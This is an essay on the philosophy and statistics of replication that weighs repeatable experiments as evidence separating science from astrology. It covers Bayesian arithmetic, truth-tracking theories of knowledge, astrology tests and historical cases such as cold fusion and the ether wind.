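# Reproducibility of experiments as evidence that science tracks the truth and astrology does not

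## The question and the terms it needs

People who defend science against astrology often appeal to repeatable experiments. If a chemist reports that a liquid boils at 78 degrees, other chemists can test it, and when they keep getting 78, it becomes hard to believe that the figure has nothing to do with the liquid. Philosophers of science ask how good this reasoning is and how widely it applies. The question has also had practical importance for researchers since the early 2010s, because many published results, especially in psychology, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

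The reasoning matters because astrologers can cite most of the other things that people cite in favour of a science. Like chemists, they can point to years of training, textbooks, colleagues who agree, customers who come back and a long run of cases that came out as expected. The Harris Poll's *Astrology Survey* (2024) describes Americans turning to astrology for comfort and relief. Astrologers are also confident in their skill. Greenberg and Ferretti's *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (2024) describes a test in which people matched strangers to their birth charts. Of the 172 participants with astrological experience, 88% expected beforehand to beat chance.

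An outsider who trusts the chemist and not the astrologer therefore needs to give a reason, and some obvious reasons are circular. "Chemistry is true" is the point in dispute. "Scientists reject astrology" assumes that scientists are the people to ask. Even the objection that no known physical force could link a planet to someone's character relies on physics, and so on science.

The outsider needs a sign that one group's beliefs track the truth. A belief tracks the truth when people would hold it if the claim were true and would not hold it if the claim were false. The chemist argues that if the liquid had boiled at 90 degrees, the textbooks would give 90. Training and confidence are not reliable signs, since a person can train for years in a false doctrine. Satisfied clients are little better, because a reading can comfort someone whether or not the planets affect what it describes.

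### What astrologers claim

Astrologers hold that the positions of the sun, moon and planets at a person's birth are related to their character and the events of their life. The popular version uses only the sun sign, the zodiac sign (Aries, Pisces and so on) that goes with a date of birth. Most practising astrologers use the natal chart, a map of the sky at the time and place of birth.

Greenberg and Ferretti, who designed their test with the help of six astrologers, describe the basics that many practitioners agree on. The chart has twelve houses, each for an area of life; some astrologers connect the second house with money. Each house has a zodiac sign, which affects how that area of life goes. The planets fall in particular houses and signs. An astrologer might read Mars in the third house as influencing how a person communicates. Astrologers disagree about much else, including how to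 assign signs to houses.

The difference between sun signs and full charts matters for a fair test of astrology. Greenberg and Ferretti had earlier tested sun signs alone, and astrologers complained that this was "baby or tabloid astrology". A claim also has to be precise to be testable. "Your month of birth says a lot about you" is too vague, but "People born in February are more empathic than those born in other months" is precise enough. Greenberg and Ferretti made up the February claim as an illustration, and astrologers need not accept it.

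About a quarter of Americans believe in astrology. Pew Research Center's *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers* reports that 27% of adults believed in it in October 2024, based on a survey of 9,593 people, compared with 29% in 2017. The 2024 figure was 43% among women under 50. Yi and Hogenboom-Jones, in *Paranormal Phenomena Met With Skepticism in U.S*, report a May 2025 Gallup poll in which 55% of adults said they did not believe in astrology, and most of the rest were split between belief and uncertainty. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults consulted astrology or a horoscope at least once a year. Most people who used astrology, tarot cards or fortune tellers did so for fun, and only 1% of adults relied on them a lot for major decisions.

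The share of adults who consult a fortune teller, a horoscope or some other way to see the future varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* reports 47% in South Africa, 45% in India, 9% in the United States and 4% in Greece. The US figure is far below the 28% in the other survey, probably because its question was specifically about seeing the future.

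### Repeating a study

Suppose researchers test the February claim by giving 1,200 people an empathy questionnaire, and find that those born in February score higher on average. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data, and it succeeds if the new result agrees with the first by a stated measure. In a direct replication, a second team keeps the original method as closely as it can, giving the same questionnaire to another 1,200 people and making the same comparison. In a conceptual replication, the team tests the same hypothesis by a different method, perhaps by asking friends to rate each person's empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* places the two on a continuum, since a new study can differ from the original in many ways and to varying degrees.

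Two other checks need no new data. Computational reproducibility means getting the same numbers again from the same data and the same analysis. Robustness means getting the same finding from other reasonable analyses of the same data, such as one that allows for age. Neither check protects against bad data. If the researchers copied birth dates wrongly, the same wrong answer will appear every time anyone runs the analysis. Social Science Space's *A psychologist explains replication and why it's not the same as reproducibility* (2025) therefore warns that incorrect research can still be reproducible. Different checks can also give different results. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related in SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined claims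 from the social and behavioural sciences.

A replication can establish different things depending on what the second team changes. Stefan Schmidt's 2009 paper *Shall we really do it again?*, which psychologists cite widely, lists five functions of replication. To control for sampling error, the possibility that the first 1,200 people were unusual by chance, the team recruits new participants and changes as little else as possible. To control for artifacts, which are results caused by a flaw in the set-up such as a faulty thermometer, the team changes the setting and the measurements. The same changes can also control for fraud. To test whether a result generalizes, the team draws its participants from a different population. To verify the underlying hypothesis, the team varies the instructions, the setting and the measurements while trying to keep the participants alike. Schmidt calls a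 study that serves only this last purpose a "conceptual replication" and treats the rest as variants of direct replication.

Other writers use these words differently, sometimes with the meanings swapped. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found disciplines using them in "different and sometimes contradictory ways". According to Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his group at Stanford used "reproducible research" in the early 1990s for work whose figures a colleague could rebuild from the authors' data and programs with a single command. Later writers in that tradition kept "replication" for studies with new data. In 2009 a machine-learning workshop paper by Drummond swapped their meanings with hardly any justification, and others followed.

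The Association for Computing Machinery adopted the swapped meanings in 2016 and, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), reversed them in 2020. Economists and political scientists mostly use "replication" for everything. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that has run several of the largest replication efforts, called some of them "Reproducibility Projects" even though they collected new data. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls the usage "kind of a mess" and settles on "reproducibility" for the same data and analysis, "robustness" for the same data and a different analysis, and "replicability" for new data.

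The word "replicable" is ambiguous. Stahel (2025), in *Replicability*, points out that "this claim is not replicable" ought to mean that nobody can repeat the study, either because the authors left out details or because the event happened only once, like the Big Bang. People usually mean that somebody repeated the study and got a different result.

### Chance, and a coin

The remaining terms come from statistics and can be explained with a coin. Someone suspects that a coin favours one side, tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads. A fair coin could do that. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the expected ten heads, in either direction, if the coin is fair. Here that means 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer, and the p-value is about 0.04. Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold set by convention.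 The probability that the coin is fair is a different quantity, though it is easily confused with the p-value. It also depends on how common biased coins are, and the 20 tosses contain no information about that.

A false positive is a result that reports an effect where there is none. Anyone who tests fair coins by the rule above will wrongly call about four in a hundred biased. Running more tests makes at least one false positive more likely. Greenberg and Ferretti compared practitioners of 20 types of astrology with random guessing, and noted that at a threshold of 0.05 they should expect about one type to look different from guessing by luck alone.

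Effect size is how large a difference or association is, not how certain we are that it differs from zero. For the coin, it is the distance between the true chance of heads and one half. With enough data, even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value. A coin that lands heads 50.2% of the time will usually give a p-value below 0.01 over a million tosses, although the bias is too small to matter to a gambler. Stahel argues that true effects are almost never exactly zero, so a researcher who collects enough data can reject the hypothesis of no effect nearly every time. For Stahel, the useful question is whether the effect exceeds some threshold of relevance. Astrology may be an exception, since many sceptics think its true effect is exactly zero.

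Small studies can also miss real effects. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A test of 20 tosses would detect this bias only about 13% of the time. A test of 200 tosses, where significance requires at least 115 heads or at most 85, would detect it about 79% of the time. A null result from 20 tosses is therefore poor evidence that the coin is fair.

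If a thousand people each toss a fair coin 20 times, about 41 of them will get a significant result. If only those 41 publish, a reader of the journals will learn of 41 coins that appear biased and none that appear fair. This is publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results more often than null results. It also exaggerates real effects. With the 60% coin, a 20-toss study needs at least 15 heads to find a significant excess, so the published estimates of the coin's chance of heads will be 75% or higher. Stahel thinks such selection, by journals and by researchers choosing among their own results, is the dominant cause of failed replications in many fields.

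The selection can happen within a single study. Someone with 20 disappointing coin tosses might drop the first five as practice, count only the left-handed ones, or decide afterwards that the hypothesis was about runs of heads. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers set out the hypothesis and the analysis in a public record before they see the data. Readers can then check the paper against the plan.

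Suppose, finally, that a second person tosses the suspect coin 20 times and gets 12 heads. The most common criterion for a successful replication is a significant result in the same direction, and this result fails it, with a p-value of 0.50. Yet 60% heads is well inside the standard 95% confidence interval from the first 20 tosses, which runs from about 51% to 91%. Twelve heads is also an ordinary result for a fair coin. According to Stahel, researchers have reached no consensus on when to call a replication successful, and the National Academies suggest that the best answer may be a matter of degree. Any replication rate therefore depends partly on the criterion used.

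### The two claims

Defenders of science claim that scientists can replicate their findings, that the tested findings accumulate into a body of knowledge on which later work builds, and that astrology has neither feature. Zwaan, Etz and colleagues report in *Making Replication Mainstream* that many philosophers of science and methodologists regard the ability to repeat studies with similar results as essential to science. Replicability is one answer to the demarcation problem, the question of what, if anything, separates science from pseudoscience. A better-known answer is falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation would count against a claim. Replicability also bears on the outsider's puzzle, because people who would be glad to see an experiment fail can repeat it too.

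The further claim is that the replication crisis tests this contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people use "crisis" to mean several things together: many fields publish almost no replications, large replication projects have often failed to get the original results, publication bias is widespread, common research practices raise the rate of false positives, and papers report methods and data incompletely. In a 2016 poll by the journal *Nature*, 52% of the scientists surveyed thought science was facing such a crisis. In SCORE, only 49% of 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion.

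An astrologer can fairly ask whether reproducibility still separates science from astrology if published findings in the social sciences fail replication about half the time. A scientist can reply that scientists ran those replications and published the failures. The strength of either point depends on how strongly a successful replication supports a claim.

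## Why a repeatable result is evidence of truth, and how strong

A successful replication is evidence for a claim only if success would have been less likely if the claim were false. The idea of tracking the truth depends on the same comparison between what happens if a claim is true and if it is false.

### Two conditions for tracking

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced tracking in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations* as part of a definition of knowledge. Under his definition, a true belief is knowledge when it meets both tracking conditions, the one about truth and the one about falsehood (*Knowledge and Scepticism*, 1988, an abridged reprint).

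The condition about falsehood covers only what would really have happened if the claim had been false, so it excludes most of the scenarios a sceptic can imagine. Suppose a driver in ordinary countryside sees a barn and believes it is a barn. If the barn had not been there, there would have been an empty field, and the driver would have believed that instead. In a district full of papier-mâché barns, the same belief no longer tracks the truth, even if the driver is looking at a real barn, because a fake might easily have stood there instead.

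The condition about truth rules out a different kind of luck. In a case Nozick takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, assassins kill a dictator, and the newspapers report the death, then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the true report. Nozick does not count this as knowledge, since anyone who had seen the denials would have given up the belief.

Nozick later adds that the person's method should stay the same in the comparison. Barrington discusses the example behind this refinement in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*. A grandmother can see that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows he is well, because looking at him is a good method. Despite this refinement, Barrington offers thirteen new counterexamples to the theory.

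In *Sensitivity and Closure*, Roush (2012) replaces Nozick's conditionals with probabilities. The person must have a high probability of not believing the claim if it is false, and of believing it if it is true. Roush first proposed this in a 2005 book. Arló-Costa (2006) reviews that book in *Tracking Truth* and gives both thresholds as 0.95.

Roush made the change because Nozick's version depends on which imagined situation most resembles the real one. Suppose someone is looking at a tree. A cosmic ray could vaporise the tree and then, through some odd property, look exactly like it. Physically, that situation is closer to the actual world than one in which landscapers haul the tree away with a truck. Yet the cosmic ray seems irrelevant to whether the person knows a tree is there, because it is so improbable. With probabilities, each way for the claim to be false counts in proportion to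 how likely it is. Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities follow a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, and that Roush has therefore in effect changed the subject.

A standard objection to Nozick's account is that it allows someone to know one thing, correctly deduce another from it, and still not know the second. Someone sitting in Jerusalem knows they are there, on this account, because if they were in the next town they would believe that instead. If they are in Jerusalem, they are not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while scientists feed their brain false experiences. But a person in the tank would still believe they were not in it, so that belief does not track the truth. The person in Jerusalem therefore knows where they are and can deduce that they are not in the tank, but does not know that they are not in the tank. Nozick accepts this result, but many philosophers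 think it is reason enough to reject his account.

Roush answers that people can know some things they do not track. In the 2005 version, a person knows whatever they track and whatever they knowingly deduce from things they know. But errors build up along a chain of deductions. With every threshold at 0.95, the guaranteed probability of not believing a falsehood drops to about 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two and 0.81 after three. In 2012 Roush therefore required the conclusion to lie within a fixed number of steps of something the person tracks, with one step as the basic case.

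Kvanvig, in *Truth-tracking and the value of knowledge*, thinks the objection may no longer be decisive after Roush's work. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, argues that tracking plus deduction makes knowledge much too easy, and suggests that tracking might do better as part of a theory of evidence. The outsider choosing between the chemist and the astrologer needs only a theory of evidence, because they are deciding how much someone's belief in a claim should count in its favour, whether or not that belief qualifies as knowledge.

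If a belief meets both of Roush's thresholds at 0.95, people are more than 19 times as likely to hold it if the claim is true as if it is false. That figure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If people would hold the belief equally often either way, the ratio is 1, and learning that they hold it should not change the outsider's confidence in the claim.

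People can be confident in a belief, agree on it and find it useful while the ratio stays at 1. *Does Astrology Work?*, from Reality's Last Stand, reports that the confident astrologers in Greenberg and Ferretti's matching test did no better than guessing. In *Artifacts in reasoning*, Dean and Kelly point to two large schools that divide the zodiac differently. Tens of thousands of Western astrologers find from experience that people born under one stretch of sky, which they call Scorpio, are intense, while hundreds of thousands of Eastern astrologers call the same stretch Libra and find those people relaxed. The astrologers within each school agree, but at least one school is wrong. The comfort clients get from a reading is also no evidence that astrology is true.

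### Reversed palms and wrong charts

We can directly test whether a belief depends on its supposed cause by changing the cause and seeing whether the belief changes too. If someone secretly swaps the chemist's alcohol for water, the thermometer will climb past 78 degrees to 100, whatever the chemist expects.

The psychologist Ray Hyman made a similar swap. In *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, Hyman (2012) recalls reading palms for money as a teenager. His palmistry books made quite specific claims, such as that a break in the head line a third of the way across the palm meant a serious illness of the head or brain at around 30. Clients often confirmed such statements, and by his second year at university Hyman was sure that palmistry worked. Then a friend, the magician Stanley Jaks, suggested telling a client the opposite of what the lines indicated. The reading was a great success. Hyman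 got the same result with more clients, and changed his degree from journalism to psychology to find out why.

Readings seem accurate partly because clients supply much of the meaning themselves. *The cold reading technique* (1988) describes how a reader makes calculated guesses about a client and builds on the reactions. This starts with the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a general description as uniquely true of themselves. Hyman thinks that clients can interpret even specific statements in many ways, because words get much of their meaning from what the listener brings to them.

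Geoffrey Dean, a researcher and critic of astrology, tried the same reversal with birth charts. *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* (Dean and Kelly, 2003) reports that clients praised readings that reversed the chart's meaning as highly as authentic ones. In a stricter version, described in *The effect of horoscopes on women’s relationships* (Blackmore and Seebold, 2001), Dean gave people both their own chart and a reversed one and asked which was theirs. They did no better than chance. This is stronger evidence than Hyman's, because clients can praise a wrong reading out of politeness, but politeness gives them no reason to choose one chart over the other.

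Astrologers also use wrong charts by mistake. Dean and Kelly quote a British astrologer who says this has happened to many colleagues and that "some of the best readings have been with wrong charts". The astrologer attributes this to psychic ability. If that is right, the insight did not come from the planets at the client's birth, and the natal chart was unnecessary.

McRitchie (2023), a defender of astrology, replies that clients' acceptance of the wrong chart is "merely anecdotal evidence", and knows of no well-designed study of it. This objection is fair for the accidental cases and for Hyman, who kept no count and knew which readings he had reversed. It is weaker against Dean's deliberate reversals. But those test only whether clients' approval depends on the chart, and it seems not to. The planets might still affect character even if clients can't tell whether a reading is right, so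 a test of astrology itself needs a measure other than clients' approval.

### The argument from repetition

Few people can manipulate the cause behind every scientific claim they hear about. Repeated experiments give them an indirect check, and the argument for relying on repetition has three premises.

1. If an effect is real, competent repetitions of the experiment usually find it.
2. If it is not real, independent repetitions rarely find it.
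3. Independent repetitions have found it.

The conclusion is that the effect is probably real.

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists do not take even their own observations seriously until they have repeated them, because only repetition can convince them that they are not looking at an isolated coincidence. The statistician Ronald Fisher made a similar point in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), where he held that no single experiment, however significant, is enough to establish a phenomenon. He considered a phenomenon experimentally demonstrable when we know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

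Fisher's test corresponds to premise 1, and Popper's worry about coincidence to premise 2. Popper would not have accepted the conclusion as worded, because he denied that any amount of repetition makes a theory probable. The rest of the argument is therefore closer to Bayes than to Popper.

Premise 1 holds when the repetitions have high statistical power. Premise 2 is less secure. If chance were the only source of false successes, a repetition would give a significant result in the original direction only 2.5% of the time when no effect exists. Two other things can raise that figure.

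Publication bias affects replications as well as original studies. If 20 teams repeat a study of an effect that does not exist, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a significant result in the same direction as the original. Readers who hear only about that result need to know how many teams tried.

A false result can also repeat because the original experiment and its repetitions share a flaw. Using separate laboratories does not rule this out. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), an online essay on flaws in published research, quotes an internal survey by the drug company Bayer of 67 projects that had started from published findings. Findings that several independent groups had published were no more likely than others to hold up when Bayer's own scientists checked them. Those groups may have shared methods, or the journals may have filtered their results in the same way.

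### Bayes' rule, with numbers

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the argument once someone supplies the probabilities. Its simplest form uses odds, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten hypotheses tested in a field is true, and the first study of each has 50% power and a 5% false positive rate. A significant positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. It raises the odds that the hypothesis is true from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of 53%, only slightly better than even.

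A second team now runs a larger study with 90% power. It counts only a significant result in the original direction as a success, so the chance of a false success is 2.5%. If the study succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.025 = 36, and the odds rise to 40 to 1, a probability of 98%. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.975, or about 0.10, and the probability drops to 10%, almost exactly what it was before the original study.

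The first step of this calculation is the core of a famous paper. John Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), asked what proportion of significant findings are true. If *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, the answer is

power × *R* / (power × *R* + false positive rate)

If *R* is 1/9, power is 0.50 and the false positive rate is 0.05, the formula gives the same 53%. Most statistically significant findings are false when power times *R* is smaller than the false positive rate, as happens in a field that uses small studies to test many hypotheses that are unlikely to be true.

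Ioannidis then added bias, meaning the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance after trying several analyses. If that share is 10%, the 53% in the example falls to about 30%. With the same bias, a positive result from a large randomised trial is right only about 85% of the time, assuming 80% power and a hypothesis that was as likely to be true as false before the trial.

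Suppose scientists believe in an effect exactly when a study finds it. Their chance of believing in an effect that isn't real is the study's false positive rate, and their chance of believing in a real one is its power. Their beliefs therefore meet both of Roush's thresholds for tracking only if the false positive rate is below 5% and the power is above 95%. If they wait until the original study and one replication have both succeeded, they will accept only about one in 800 false claims. But they will also accept only 45% of true ones, because the first study misses half and the second misses a tenth of the rest. So requiring replication protects them well against false beliefs, but they also need studies with high power to recognise the true effects.

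### The same flaw twice

The 98% figure assumes that a false result can pass the replication only by chance. If both studies share a flaw that has a 30% chance of reproducing the error, a false result will pass the replication about 32% of the time, including the small chance of a lucky success in the other 70% of cases. The likelihood ratio then drops from 36 to just under 3, and a successful replication raises the probability that the result is true only from 53% to 76%.

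More repetitions of the same kind hardly help. They can make chance an implausible explanation, but each one reproduces the flaw. Even if a real effect always produced a success, an endless run of successes would be only 1 / 0.30, or 3.3, times as probable under a real effect as under a false one. The probability that the effect is real could therefore never rise above about 79%.

With 90% power it does not even reach that level, and it starts to fall after the first success. A test with that power misses a real effect one time in ten, so a long run of successes with no failures begins to look suspicious. *The Replication Crisis* makes a similar point about psychology papers that report several small experiments, all with significant results. Those experiments have such low power that a paper would be very unlikely to get significant results in every one, even if all the effects were real.

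Averaging more answers reduces their random error but not the error they share. The essay illustrates this with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose each of a billion people in China knows the emperor's height to within a metre. By the usual rule for averages, the mean of their answers would be within about 0.03 millimetres of his height. But almost none of them have seen him, and they have heard the same stories, so the mean is a precise measurement of the folklore.

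Even physicists, who have some of the best instruments in science, have trouble with errors of this sort. The essay cites an analysis of 306 estimates of particle properties, in which 7% fell outside a range that should have contained all but 2%.

One finding in astrology was repeated for the wrong reason. Blackmore and Seebold describe a 1978 study by Mayo, White and Eysenck that found a weak link between sun signs and personality. People born under six of the signs, including Aries, Leo and Sagittarius, described themselves as slightly more outgoing than people born under the other six, as astrologers would predict. In 1994, Rooij found the same pattern, but only among people who knew some astrology. They had probably learned what their sign was supposed to be like and filled in the questionnaire accordingly. Any number of teams could have replicated the link by giving the same questionnaire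 to the same sort of people, and they would have missed this flaw unless they compared people who knew some astrology with people who didn't.

McRitchie disputes this explanation. Hardly anyone knows the position of the moon at their birth or their ascendant (the sign rising on the horizon), so McRitchie argues that knowledge of astrology should not affect results based on those. McRitchie cites Robert Currey's reanalysis of Dean's data, which found weak links for both. This is the right kind of check because it removes the suspected flaw, but it uses old data. A 1996 study by Clarke, which Blackmore and Seebold summarise, used the sun, the moon and the ascendant and found no support for astrologers' predictions about outgoing and emotional people. New data on the moon and ascendant would be stronger evidence than another reanalysis.

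Changing the method makes it less likely that one flaw can explain every result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Hans Radder, in which several experiments with different kinds of thermometer give the same boiling point for a fluid. A bad batch of mercury thermometers would mislead every laboratory that bought from it, but not a laboratory that used an electronic sensor.

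Testing a claim with a different method can make it much more probable, even when the new method is no better than the old. The claim discussed earlier stood at 76% after a replication that might have shared the original experiment's flaw. If a third team then succeeds with a different method, which also has a 30% chance of producing a false success through an unrelated flaw, the probability rises to about 90%. Two mediocre methods with unrelated weaknesses support the claim better than one mediocre method could after a thousand repetitions. If the new method had no such flaw, the figure would be 99%.

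All this assumes that the different methods test the same claim, which researchers often dispute when a conceptual replication fails.

### Starting from one in a million

A prior of 10% is reasonable for a plausible hypothesis in a working science. Someone who thinks astrology conflicts with most of what we know about the world might start at one in a million. The table applies the same studies to both priors, assuming that the original study and every replication succeed. Each replication has 90% power and a 2.5% chance of a false success. The last column also assumes that a false result has a one in a thousand chance of recurring every time because of a shared flaw.

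| Successful replications after the original | Prior of 10% | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a million, small risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One | 98% | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Two | 99.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Three | over 99.99% | 32% | 0.7% |
| Four | over 99.99% | 94% | 0.7% |

An original study and one replication would persuade almost anyone of the plausible hypothesis, but a sceptic would still have good reason to think the implausible one false. Sceptics who are unconvinced by a single replicated result in astrology are therefore not necessarily applying a double standard, because they can use the same rule as everyone else and start from different odds.

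Evidence can still persuade a sceptic who starts with a low prior. After four clean replications, the sceptic should be 94% sure of the effect. If the first three replications succeed but the fourth fails, the probability falls from 32% to about 5%. Only a sceptic with a prior of exactly zero would be treating the denial of astrology as unfalsifiable, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

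The last column shows that repetition alone is unlikely to convince the sceptic. A one-in-a-thousand risk of a shared flaw hardly matters for the plausible hypothesis. But for a claim that starts at one in a million, a hidden flaw remains a far better explanation than a real effect, and repeating the experiment in the same way can never bring the probability above 1%. Before asking for a fifth repetition, the sceptic should ask for different methods and for experimenters who would be glad to see the effect fail. The rule does not determine how low the prior should be, and an astrologer who thinks the tradition already has centuries of support will start much higher.

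### Repeated failures

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to someone who trusts a finding and then hears of failed replications, a case Brian Earp and David Trafimow consider in *Replication, Falsification, and the Crisis of Confidence in Social Psychology* (2015). A single failure does not refute the finding, because every experiment relies on background assumptions, and any of them might have been wrong this time. For instance, the second team might have used a poor translation of the questionnaire. Earp and Trafimow use a Bayesian model to show that failures can still lower confidence, and that their effect accumulates. Each failure multiplies the odds that the finding is true by a factor below 1, provided that a failure is more likely when the finding is false than when it is true.

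A failed replication lowers confidence more when the replication has higher power. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of a finding. If the replications have 50% power, each failure roughly halves the odds that the finding is true, and five failures lower the researcher's confidence to 24%. At 90% power, one failure lowers it to 48% and two lower it to 9%.

Independence matters as much for failed replications as for successful ones. Five failures from one laboratory with a broken instrument are only slightly stronger evidence against a finding than one failure. When several careful teams with different equipment all fail, a defender of the finding has to suppose that each team went wrong separately, which becomes harder to believe with every new team.

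## When repetition misleads or settles nothing

Scientists have sometimes dismissed results that other laboratories repeated, and have sometimes kept a theory after a careful experiment went against it. Norton (2021) argues in *Replicability of Experiment* that no universal principle determines when a replication should count.

### The missing principle

Norton, a philosopher of science, starts with a rule that most scientists would accept. A successful replication is a good indicator that an experiment found a real effect, and a failed one is a good indicator that it did not. To be a principle of logic, the rule would have to work like "either P is true or P is false", which holds whatever statement replaces P.

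The rule about replication is much vaguer. Someone has to decide whether a second experiment repeats the first or only looks similar. The phrase "good indicator" doesn't settle how much a second success adds to the first, or how to weigh four successes against three failures. Norton mainly objects that the rule has exceptions, because scientists sometimes have reason to discount a success and sometimes a failure. A full statement of the rule would have to specify when it applies, and Norton doubts that anyone can do that in general terms.

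Norton thinks that facts about the particular case justify each inference, and he sorts these facts into two classes. The first covers the conditions under which the effect would show up if it existed, including whether it could produce the result at all. The second covers confounding conditions, which can imitate the effect when it is absent or hide it when it is present. In a drug trial, the drug must be capable of doing something and must go only to the treated group. Norton rejects trials of homeopathic remedies because the remedies contain no active ingredient. Random assignment and blinding deal with confounding because they leave only the drug to explain a difference between the groups.

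Replication mainly tests for confounding, because changing the operator, laboratory or batch of materials rules out a cause specific to the old one. Without such changes, a result can recur for years and remain in doubt. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* mentions DAMA/LIBRA, whose team has reported a dark matter signal for decades that no other experiment has corroborated. Even a perfect series of replications does not show that the supposed cause could produce the result.

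People get the probabilities they put into Bayes' rule from the sort of facts Norton describes, so two scientists who disagree about the facts can both follow the rule and reach opposite conclusions. This is a reason to doubt that the rule is the universal principle that Norton says does not exist.

### Ulcers and cold fusion

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and spicy food. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took biopsies from 100 patients and found that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was associated with ulcers and with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Every patient with a duodenal ulcer had it. When they sent a full paper to the *Lancet* in 1984, the editors could not find a reviewer who believed it. The microbiologist Martin Skirrow then repeated the work, got similar results and told the journal, which published the paper unchanged.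 By 1987, researchers as far apart as China, Peru and the Soviet Union had found the bacterium in patients with gastritis and, to a lesser extent, ulcers. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The doubters had believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, which would mean that any bacteria in a biopsy were contamination. Contamination might explain one laboratory's findings, but it became a poor explanation once laboratories all over the world found the same thing, and doctors had to give up the belief about acid. Marshall also drank a beaker of the bacteria and developed gastritis. Norton calls this more of a media stunt than controlled science, but it did at least test whether the bacterium caused the illness, which biopsies alone could not do.

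Cold fusion had a more mixed record. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, but normally needs enormous temperatures. In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved fusion on a laboratory bench. They had used palladium electrodes to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, and they reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. A panel advising the US Department of Energy counted five experiments that found excess heat and thirteen that did not. Norton points out that this ratio is hardly enough to dismiss an effect that would be very useful if it were real.

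The panel's stronger reasons came from nuclear physics. If fusion had produced the heat, it should also have produced about a billion times more neutrons than Fleischmann and Pons reported. Scientists jokingly called the absence of deaths the "dead-graduate-student problem", because that much radiation should have killed everyone in the room. The chemists had hoped that palladium would squeeze deuterium atoms close enough together to fuse. But deuterium atoms in palladium stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart, which is farther than the 0.074 nanometres between the two atoms in a molecule of ordinary deuterium gas.

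Edmund Storms, a supporter, filled nearly ten pages of a 2007 book with a table of successful experiments. He conceded that the effect does not appear on demand, and blamed conditions nobody yet understands. To explain the missing neutrons, supporters favoured a reaction that produces helium without them. In standard physics that reaction is about ten million times weaker than the alternatives, and the panel knew of no way for the surrounding metal to change this. A second government review, in 2004, reached much the same conclusions as the first. Both sides appealed to reproducibility and had largely the same experimental evidence, but they disagreed about what fusion inside palladium should look like, and replication could not settle that.

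### An ether wind and answered prayers

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. The earth's motion through it should have produced a kind of headwind, detectable by comparing the speed of light in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this wind and failed to find it. Their null result is now foundational for Einstein's special theory of relativity.

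Dayton Miller, who was president of the American Physical Society and had earlier worked with Morley, repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment on Mount Wilson in California with one of the most sensitive instruments of its kind. In December 1925 he reported an ether wind of 10 kilometres per second. This was less than the roughly 30 that the earth's motion would suggest, but if the wind was real, relativity was wrong.

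Einstein thought that an undiscovered error was far more likely. The physicist Hans Thirring pointed out that a wind from a fixed direction in space should seem to swing round the compass every day as the earth turns, but in about 95% of Miller's observations it pointed to the north-west. Einstein suspected temperature, because a difference of a tenth of a degree in the air along the light's path could produce an effect as large as Miller's. Miller replied that he had taken elaborate precautions against this. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the positive results were correlated with temperature variations in the apparatus, so Miller's many readings shared an error.

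Norton's last case is prayer for the sick. In 1988 Randolph Byrd reported a double-blind trial in a coronary care unit, in which patients whom others prayed for recovered better than the rest. William Harris and colleagues found a similar benefit for heart patients in 1999. These results did not persuade sceptics, some of whom were religious. In 2001 a Catholic, a Protestant and a Jew jointly wrote that they had planned their own trial but then decided the whole idea was unsound. Doctors know why an antibiotic's effect should depend on the dose, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the amount or type of prayer should matter. The three therefore saw no reason to expect divine help to appear as a difference in recovery rates.

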